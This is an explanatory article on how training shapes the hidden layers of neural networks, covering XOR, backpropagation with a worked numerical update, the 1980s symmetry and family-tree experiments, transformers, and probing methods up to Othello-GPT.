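# How Training Shapes the Hidden Layers of Deep Neural Networks

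## Hidden layers and what they are for

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, each made of many simple arithmetic units. Such programs recognise images, translate and produce text. Their designers choose the layout, collect examples of inputs with the outputs they want, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to those in the examples. They do not write the rules for producing an answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The examples specify the output but not what the layers in between, called hidden layers, should compute.

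Researchers have found that training produces a good deal of structure in the hidden layers. We need some vocabulary before discussing how this structure forms and whether anyone could have specified or predicted it in advance.

### The parts of a network

A unit, or neuron, receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and puts the total through a fixed function, the activation function. The result is a single number, the unit's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ:

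a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the oldest kind of unit, f is a step function, so the activation is 1 if the total z exceeds zero and 0 otherwise. The same unit is often described without a bias, as turning on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which equals −b. Training uses the slope of f, and a step is flat everywhere except at its jump, so a smoother function is needed. Networks of the 1980s commonly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, became popular later.

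The units of a neural network are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer, such as one score per kind of animal. Any layer between them is a hidden layer, and a network with several hidden layers is called deep. A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer, from input to output.

The training data are pairs of inputs and desired outputs. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, for example by adding up the squared differences. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for every weight and bias, including those deep inside the network. The slope is how fast the loss would change if that weight or bias increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight and bias a little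 in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. Training repeats these steps, often many thousands of times.

The weights also need starting values. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explained in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that equal values do not work, because hidden units that start out alike receive the same corrections and stay alike. They used small random weights instead, which is still standard practice. These starting weights are called the initialisation. A random-number generator produces them from a single number, the seed, so two training runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights.

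### A task that needs a hidden layer

Rumelhart and colleagues described networks without hidden layers as essentially mapping similar inputs to similar outputs, where similarity means overlap between the patterns. This lets them handle inputs that were not in the training data, but the overlap depends on a coding that comes from outside the network and may not suit the task.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the classic example of a mismatch between which inputs are similar and which need the same output. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. So 00 and 11 must both give 0, and 01 and 10 must both give 1, although the inputs in each pair differ in both digits.

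No single weighted sum and threshold computes this. Suppose some weights w₁ and w₂ and some threshold θ did, so that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ exactly when the answer is 1. The four inputs then impose four conditions:

- Input 00 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Input 10 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Input 01 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Input 11 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

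Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, wrote out these inequalities for the opposite case, where the answer is 1 when the two inputs agree. They were studying Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine in which a set of fixed detectors feeds one trainable weighted sum. Researchers already knew that the perceptron's learning rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist, and Minsky and Papert asked which tasks have such weights.

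Minsky and Papert had a second proof that also applies to tasks beyond XOR. XOR does not change when its two inputs trade places, so if the weights (w₁, w₂) work, (w₂, w₁) work too, and so does the average of the two. With equal weights, the sum depends only on how many inputs are on, and its graph against that count is a straight line. The answer has to go from off to on and back to off as the count rises, but a straight line cannot cross the threshold twice. The same reasoning covers parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of n inputs is on. If every detector depends on at most k inputs, the averaged sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the count. Parity flips n times as the count goes from 0 to n, so the polynomial must have degree at least n, and at least one detector must depend on all n inputs. Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed k is enough to judge whether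 a drawn figure is all in one piece.

### What one hidden unit changes

Adding one hidden unit lets a network compute XOR. In Rumelhart and colleagues' example, both inputs connect to the hidden unit and directly to the output unit, all with weights of +1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

| Input | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden activation | Sum at output unit | Output |
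|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its negative weight then cancels the output that the direct connections would otherwise produce. The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit, so the four patterns become 000, 010, 100 and 111, which a single weighted sum can classify correctly. Pattern 11 used to differ from 01 and from 10 in one digit, and now it differs from each in two, so the hidden unit has changed which inputs count as similar. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that the task would have needed no hidden unit if the third digit had been supplied from outside the network.

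The effect is clearer in a network without the direct connections, where all input must pass through the hidden layer. Suppose one hidden unit turns on when at least one input is on (threshold 0.5), and a second turns on only when both are (threshold 1.5). Inputs 01 and 10 have nothing in common, but they produce the same hidden pattern, 10, as the task requires. The output unit then only has to subtract the second hidden unit from the first.

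The same construction computes parity with more hidden units. With n hidden units, the first can turn on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. Output weights that alternate between +1 and −1 then give a total of 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. Each hidden unit depends on all the inputs, as the 1967 theorem requires. Minsky and Papert knew that machines with a middle layer of threshold units can compute parity, though they held that connectedness would still take an exponential number of terms. In the 1960s, nobody had a learning rule for the middle layer that matched the perceptron's guaranteed rule for a single layer.

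### Why the activation function has to bend

The step in the XOR network's hidden unit is essential. If the hidden unit passed on its sum, x₁ + x₂, unaltered, the output unit would receive x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ + x₂), which is −x₁ − x₂. This is still a weighted sum of the inputs, which the proof above rules out.

This holds for layers of any size. Write a layer's weights as a matrix W, its biases as a vector b, and leave out the activation function. Two such layers in a row compute

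W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the right-hand side is one linear layer with weights W₂W₁. A hundred of them collapse in the same way. Extra linear layers therefore add nothing to what a network can compute, although they do affect the course that training takes, and theorists study them for that reason.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

With a bend in the activation function, one hidden layer is in principle enough for almost anything. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with N hidden units and an output that is a weighted sum of their activations:

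G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Here σ is any continuous function that levels off at 0 on one side and at 1 on the other. For each hidden unit, y is the list of incoming weights, θ is the bias, and α is the weight to the output. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, however small, some choice of N and the weights keeps G within that margin of f at every point. In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) reached a similar result by another route in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* and extended it to activation functions with jumps.

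A network with one input shows why this is plausible. A hidden unit with a very large input weight computes nearly a step function. A step up at 0.3 and a step down at 0.4 together make a block over that interval, and the output weights set its height. Enough narrow blocks side by side can follow any continuous curve. This construction is in effect a lookup table, and Hornik and colleagues proved a similar result, that n hidden units are enough to match any n data points exactly.

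The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. Cybenko's proof gives no upper bound on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Cybenko suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". But Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, later showed that for one class of functions, roughly those without too much rapid oscillation, the squared error of the best network shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n as the number n of hidden units grows.

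The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the weights. Hornik and colleagues listed "inadequate learning" first among the possible causes when a network fails in practice, ahead of too few hidden units and targets that the input does not determine. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and saw two failures. Both networks had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. They gave the right answers for 00 and 10 but output 0.5 for 01 and 11, and further training only made the weights larger. Yves Chauvin, a student of Rumelhart and colleagues, found that extra hidden units sped up learning, reducing the average number of presentations needed from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

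The theorem also does not determine what the hidden units will do in a network that succeeds. One of the successful XOR runs, which took 558 passes through the four patterns, used the same layout as the hand-built network above, with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. Its hidden unit turned on only when both inputs were off, because each input had a weight of −6.4 to it. When on, the hidden unit switched off the output unit, which was on by default, through a weight of −9.4. The trained network gives the right answer on all four inputs, as the hand-built one does, but its hidden unit detects when neither input is on rather than when both are. The input–output table therefore did not determine what the hidden unit would detect, even in a network with only one.

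### Layouts in use

In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, instead applies one small set of weights at every position in the image. This is one way for the designer to impose structure. Barez and colleagues describe an early study of such a network, in which Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the first layers detected edges and later layers detected more complicated patterns. A residual layer adds its result to its input x, giving x + f(x), whereas an ordinary layer outputs only f(x). The results of earlier layers therefore remain available to later layers unless something cancels them.

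The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, depends on this addition. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its position. A series of transformer blocks, each with two parts, then adds to this vector.

The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. For each position i, a head computes scores for the positions it may draw on, and then adds a mixture of their contents to the stream at i. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) writes the update as

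xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σ over heads Σ over positions j of α(xᵢ, xⱼ) W xⱼ

where α is the score and W a weight matrix belonging to the head. In models that produce text from left to right, j runs only over the current position and earlier ones.

The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with its own hidden layer, which processes each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" to show how the two parts divide the work. An attention head brings information about "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and the MLP combines the two into a signal for the landmark. The MLP is computing a conjunction, as the hidden unit does in the hand-built XOR network.

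People usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs. Each neuron has a fixed vector of outgoing weights, with one weight for each dimension of the residual stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a neuron's contribution as its activation times this vector, so a neuron with activation 3 adds three times its vector to the stream. Every attention head and neuron adds to the same stream, so components many blocks apart can interact through it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that this picture is mathematically equivalent to the more familiar one of stacked blocks.

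After the last block, a final set of weights turns the stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token. In the basic form of training, the loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. The training text supplies that token, but it doesn't supply target values for any neuron or for the stream at any earlier block.

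## How the error at the output trains the hidden units

An output unit is straightforward to correct because the training data contain the value it should have produced, but they contain no such value for a hidden unit. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that learning becomes harder with hidden units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The learning procedure must calculate how much each weight inside the network contributed to the error. Researchers call this credit assignment, although the essay *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* points out that the algorithm assigns blame.

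In their 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues described how others had handled hidden units without a good rule for training them. Some let hidden units form by simple rules that ignored the desired outputs, so nothing ensured that the units would suit the task. Others designed the hidden layer by hand. The learning rule for Boltzmann machines did fit hidden units to a task, but it needed units that switch on at random and a network that settles into equilibrium in two separate phases. Backpropagation works with ordinary units and takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos had published versions of it earlier, and David Parker and Yann Le Cun discovered it independently at about the same time as Rumelhart.

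### Deriving the error signal

Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Changing a weight slightly and running the network again to see how the loss changes also shows that weight's effect, but this is slow because it takes one run per weight.

Write zⱼ for the total input to unit j, aⱼ = f(zⱼ) for its activation, and wᵢⱼ for the weight from unit i to unit j. If dⱼ is the desired value of output unit j, the loss on one example is

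E = ½ Σⱼ (aⱼ − dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the output units. The derivation uses only the chain rule of calculus: when one quantity affects another through a third, the two slopes multiply.

1. Start with an output unit's activation. Differentiating the loss gives ∂E/∂aⱼ = aⱼ − dⱼ, the amount by which the output is too high.
2. Go back through the activation function. If f′ is its slope, the loss changes with the unit's total input at the rate δⱼ = (aⱼ − dⱼ) f′(zⱼ). This number is the unit's error signal.
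3. Find the slope for each incoming weight. The total zⱼ contains the term wᵢⱼaᵢ, so ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = δⱼaᵢ.
4. Step back to a hidden unit i. It affects the loss only through the units it feeds, and a small rise in aᵢ raises each zⱼ by wᵢⱼ times as much. Adding up these effects gives ∂E/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼδⱼ, and the hidden unit's own error signal is therefore

   δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼδⱼ

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the layer below, and so on down to the input. Then change every weight by −ηδⱼaᵢ, where η is the learning rate.

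A hidden unit's error signal is the rate at which the loss would rise if the unit's total input rose a little. It is computed from the error signals of the units downstream, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. A negative signal means that slightly more input to the hidden unit would have reduced the loss on this example, and a positive signal means that slightly less would have. The signal is the slope of the loss for one example at the current weights, and it does not specify a value the unit should reach.

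Because of the factor f′(zᵢ), some units learn more than others from the same example. A ReLU that is off has a slope of zero, so its incoming weights do not change. For a logistic unit the slope is a(1 − a), which is largest at an activation of 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that weights therefore change most for units that are not yet clearly on or off, and believed this helped keep learning stable.

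### One update with numbers

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and one output unit that returns the weighted sum of its inputs. It has no biases. The input is (1, 0) and the desired output is 1. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (0.5, 0.2) and an outgoing weight of 0.6. The second has incoming weights (0.3, −0.4) and an outgoing weight of −0.2.

The hidden activations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the output is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.24. This is 0.76 too low, and the output unit's error signal is −0.76. The rest follows from the formulas, with a learning rate of 0.1:

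| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Error signal | −0.76 × 0.6 = −0.456 | −0.76 × −0.2 = +0.152 |
| New weight from first input | 0.5 + 0.0456 = 0.5456 | 0.3 − 0.0152 = 0.2848 |
| New outgoing weight | 0.6 + 0.038 = 0.638 | −0.2 + 0.0228 = −0.1772 |

The weights from the second input do not change, because that input was 0. With the new weights, the same inputs give an output of about 0.298, and the loss falls from 0.289 to 0.247.

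We can check the first hidden unit's error signal, 0.456, by hand. Raising the unit's total input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.006 and lowers the loss by about 0.0045, which equals 0.01 times 0.456 to within rounding.

Both hidden units were active and contributed to the same error, but the update made the first respond more strongly to this input and the second less strongly, only because their outgoing weights have opposite signs. Those signs were set randomly, so although the task requires a higher output here, the starting weights determine which hidden unit's response increases to produce it. If the two outgoing weights had been swapped, the error signals would have been +0.184 and −0.552, and the update would have strengthened the second unit's response and weakened the first's.

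### Why the starting weights have to differ

Suppose instead that both hidden units start with incoming weights (0.5, 0.2) and an outgoing weight of 0.6. Each has an activation of 0.5, and the output is 0.6. Each receives an error signal of −0.24, and the update changes its first weight to 0.524 and its outgoing weight to 0.62. The units are still identical, so the next update will change them in the same way. Together they behave like a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1.24. A network without direct connections from input to output needs two different hidden units to learn XOR, so such a pair could never learn it.

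More data does not make two identical units differ, since both are trained on the same examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that computing each update from a small random batch of examples does not either. But a difference in either their incoming or their outgoing weights is enough. For example, two units with equal incoming weights but different outgoing weights receive different error signals, so their incoming weights become different too.

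Random starting weights are the usual way to break the symmetry, but not the only one. Training needs some difference between units, but it can amplify a very small one. *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019) describes a deep image network in which almost all weights started at zero and the rest had one shared value per layer, so that all the features in a layer were the same. The network was then trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A dropout rate of only 1% was enough for it to match the accuracy of a network with ordinary random weights, above 95% in both cases. A follow-up, *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), reports training without dropout, so that only tiny numerical noise from the hardware could separate the units. This sometimes worked, but in several runs the units separated too slowly for the network to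 catch up within 200 passes through the data.

### The symmetry detector

The 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues reported two experiments that examined what hidden units learn under this procedure. In the first, the input was a row of six units, each on or off, and the output unit had to come on when the row was symmetric about its centre. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, because each is on in half of the symmetric patterns and half of the asymmetric ones. The network therefore needs a hidden layer, which here had two units. Training started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

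The first hidden unit ended with these weights from the six inputs:

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

In the first hidden unit, inputs at equal distances from the centre have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetric pattern gives a total of zero, and the unit's negative bias keeps it off. The second hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, and it also stays off. The output unit has a positive bias, so it turns on when neither hidden unit inhibits it.

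The sizes of the weights also matter. Their ratio of 1:2:4 prevents mismatches in different pairs from cancelling each other completely. A mismatch in the outermost pair contributes 14.2, and the other two pairs together can cancel at most 10.8 of it. Similarly, a mismatch of 3.6 cannot fully cancel one of 7.2. Every asymmetric pattern therefore produces a positive total at one hidden unit and a negative total at the other, and the unit with the positive total turns on and suppresses the output. Other ratios would also distinguish the patterns, but this one spaces the totals of the eight possible half-rows evenly, as place values do in binary numbers.

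A separate run in the 1985 report took 1,208 sweeps and again produced weights in the ratio 1:2:4, at about 3.2, 6.2 and 12.5. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the solution was more elegant than any they had considered, and that they were surprised two hidden units were always enough. They had not known the parity solution in advance either. In one network trained on parity, with four inputs and four hidden units, the number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of inputs that were off, whichever inputs those were.

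### The family-tree network

The second experiment used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes it in full. Each fact is a triple such as "Colin, has aunt, Jennifer". The network received a person and one of twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) and had to turn on the output unit for the right person, or for both people when there were two right answers.

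Hinton chose an input coding that carried no information about which people were similar. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and only one of these units was on at a time, so Colin's pattern was no closer to his sister's than to an Italian grandfather's. The person units fed only six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of twelve, which fed a layer of six and then the 24 output units. The trees contain 104 questions of this kind, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 sweeps. A later paper by Paccanaro and Hinton, *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, gives 112 triples, which is the total if each aunt and uncle is counted separately.

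The six hidden units for people were partly readable. One mainly separated English from Italian people. Most of the others did not, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position in the family tree. A second unit encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Another encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. None of these properties appears in the input or the output. They are useful in combination with the relationships, since someone's aunt is one generation up and a person's relatives all have the same nationality. A hidden unit that captures such a rule helps with many triples.

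Hinton then tested the network on the four triples left out of training. An answer counted as correct only if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The network got all four right in one run and three in a second run with different starting weights. Direct correlations between input and output could not have produced these results, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers, never with the correct one. But four questions are a small test, and the network had seen 96% of the facts. Paccanaro and Hinton later reported that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many triples were missing. Their method, which represents each relationship as a matrix, generally completed all 112 triples when 28 were left out of training.

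To make the picture of the weights easier to read, Hinton had the program shrink each weight by 0.2% after every update, a technique called weight decay. Weights that do not affect the loss shrink toward zero, while the others settle where the gradient balances the shrinkage. The final size of a weight therefore indicates how useful it is. The task did not require weight decay, since the network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps without it.

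Weight decay, however, changes which solutions training tends to reach, because it amounts to adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Hinton noticed that it sometimes split one function between two units, each with half the weight, because the squares of two halves add up to less than the square of the whole. Some of the order in the family-tree weights may come from the decay rather than the task.

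### Do hidden units come to represent the task?

"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) states in its abstract that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". This is a fair description of the family-tree network, but it goes too far as a description of what the procedure optimizes. The formula for a hidden unit's error signal contains the slope of its activation function, its outgoing weights and the error signals downstream, but no term that measures whether the unit's activity corresponds to anything in the domain. A unit comes to encode a person's generation only if moving in that direction lowers the loss.

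None of the six person units in the family-tree network encoded sex, which is probably the first thing one would note about a person in a family tree. Hinton explained that the twelve relationships already determine the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always female. The network therefore didn't need the sex of the first person, and one of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the second. Hinton expected that adding a relationship like "spouse" would have pushed the network to encode the first person's sex.

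Other runs in the 1985 report produced hidden units that lowered the loss but didn't detect features a person would think to look for. One network had to tell a block letter T from a block letter C in any orientation. Each hidden unit saw a patch of three by three squares, and all of them shared the same weights. In the most common solution, every hidden unit was on unless part of the letter fell within its patch. A C is slightly more compact than a T, so it turned off 20 units where the T turned off 21. The output unit used that difference to tell the letters apart, although no hidden unit was itself a T detector.

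The order of events during training also fits this account. At first, the random connections make the output worse as often as they improve it, and an output of 0.5 produces less error than a confident wrong answer. Rumelhart and colleagues observed that in virtually every difficult problem the hidden units were therefore turned off first, and some of the weights became positive only later. Hidden units that are turned off represent nothing about the task, but for a while turning them off is the fastest way to reduce the error.

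Because the gradient depends only on the network's current state, training can also give a hidden unit the wrong role. The 1985 report describes a network for adding two-bit numbers with two hidden units, one of which could send its activation to the other. The network learns the lowest digit of the sum before the middle one, and it needs a hidden unit to compute that lowest digit. If training used the unit that could not send its activation to the other, information about the carry never reached the other hidden unit, and the network kept producing 4 for 3 + 3. This happened in about half of the runs. Adding one hidden unit was enough to prevent it.

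Hidden units often pick up real regularities. In the family-tree network, the narrow layer is surely part of the reason, because six units are too few to give each of the 24 people their own. The gradient also adds up the error signals from all the examples, so a change that helps with many triples gets a consistent push, while changes that each help with only one triple tend to conflict. These are reasons to expect regularities, but they don't guarantee them. Hinton wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples should be used to generalise, and could only show sensible results in particular domains. According to the 1985 report, hidden units are "much more often" hard to interpret than easy, especially when a network has more of them than it needs, because the information lies in the pattern across the layer.

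### The same signal with other losses

R&D World reported that Hinton calls today's large language models descendants of the 1980s network, since it also predicted the next word, in three-word strings. The training procedure has changed mainly at the output end. For a language model, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error signal for that token's score is p − 1, and the signal for every other token's score is that token's probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.7 and a wrong token 0.2, the signals are −0.3 and +0.2. Each signal is again the output minus the desired output, and the backward pass carries these signals through the transformer blocks using the same chain rule.

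Developers then usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, and a person, a program or another model scores it. In the simplest version, the loss for each token the model wrote is −A log p, where A is the answer's score minus the average score. The error signals are the ones above multiplied by A, so training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Credit assignment is much coarser here because one score covers the whole answer. If a long solution contains a mistake but ends with the right result, training reinforces the mistaken step as much as the others. Backpropagation still divides each token's signal precisely among the weights. Neither the scorer nor the training text provides a target for any hidden unit.

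## What it means for a hidden layer to represent something

Hinton looked at the weights of the family-tree network and concluded that one of its hidden units encoded a person's generation. A statement like this can mean any of three things:

- Information about the person's generation is present in the layer, so anyone who knew the activations could in principle work it out.
- A simple calculation on the activations, such as a weighted sum, gives the generation.
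- The network uses the generation to compute its answer.

People often confuse three claims about a layer: that it contains some information, that a simple calculation can extract that information, and that the information affects the network's output. These claims need different evidence, because a layer can contain information that no simple calculation can extract, and even easily extracted information can have no effect on the output.

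### Why presence shows little

In a plain feedforward network, each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so it has no other source of information about the input. The data processing inequality states this formally. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. The same holds for any property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a lion, so the pixels contain at least as much information about this as any hidden layer does.

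Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information than the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognize the lion in time to escape. Depth changes how accessible the information is. For example, the hidden layer of the XOR network adds no information to the two inputs, but it lets a single weighted sum and threshold compute the answer.

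In a transformer, the inequality applies to all positions of the residual stream taken together. A single position can gain information from one block to the next because attention brings it in from other positions.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio measured accessibility with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations h of one layer and computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, records h for many inputs, and trains only W and b to predict a chosen property. Nothing from the probe's training flows back into the network. The probe's loss also has no poor local minima, so a low score is not the result of training getting stuck.

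Alain and Bengio tested probes for the correct category on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with residual layers. The probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels, 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and the error fell at almost every block in between. The training loss only requires the final layer's output to be right, so they call the separability of the categories in earlier layers a by-product.

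### When the probe does the work

A probe has trainable weights of its own, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the layer encodes. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task from a layer that preserves its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. A language model has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

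They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word.

| Layer | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
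| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but learned most of the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

In the last row, recurrent layers with random weights, running on ELMo's word vectors, did almost as well as ELMo's trained second layer. Random weights encode no grammar, but they preserve each word's identity, which is enough for the probe to predict most parts of speech. The trained layer's higher selectivity suggests that its accuracy depends less on recognising individual words. Alain and Bengio saw a similar effect in an untrained network for handwritten digits, where probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers, mostly at the first ReLU. Showing that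 training created what a probe finds therefore requires comparing the trained network with an untrained copy, since a probe can succeed on both.

Control tasks have drawn objections too. A word's random label depends only on which word it is, so a layer that makes word identity easy to read also makes the control task easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. This number reflects both the effort of learning the probe and the probe's mistakes.

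Researchers still use control tasks on current language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

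### Erasing what a probe finds

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on word prediction. High probe accuracy for a property did not guarantee that the model used it.

A common shortcut for erasing a property is to delete only the direction the probe found, meaning the weighted sum of activations it uses, but this can leave the property in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read y perfectly from the second. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't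 change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the layer still contains y in both cases.

Jiang found this in small networks trained on tasks such as running parity. New probes recovered almost all of their accuracy after the deletion, in one case reaching 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before. Jiang then deleted directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. On parity and on a task of combining permutations, deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%, which indicates that the networks had depended on the information.

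One training run of the tenth combination, parity with an architecture called Mamba, went differently. After 23 deletions, a new linear probe could predict parity no better than chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. It therefore didn't depend on the linearly readable form of parity that the deletions had removed. But the network's output depends on its input only through the edited layer, so by the data processing inequality that layer must still have contained parity in some form that a linear probe misses.

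### Othello-GPT

An intervention can also replace information instead of removing it. If a layer represents some state of affairs, editing its activations to encode a different one should change the output in a predictable way. This test is more demanding than erasure, because almost any damage to a layer makes performance worse.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight blocks, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network's only task was to predict the next move, and it received no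 board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

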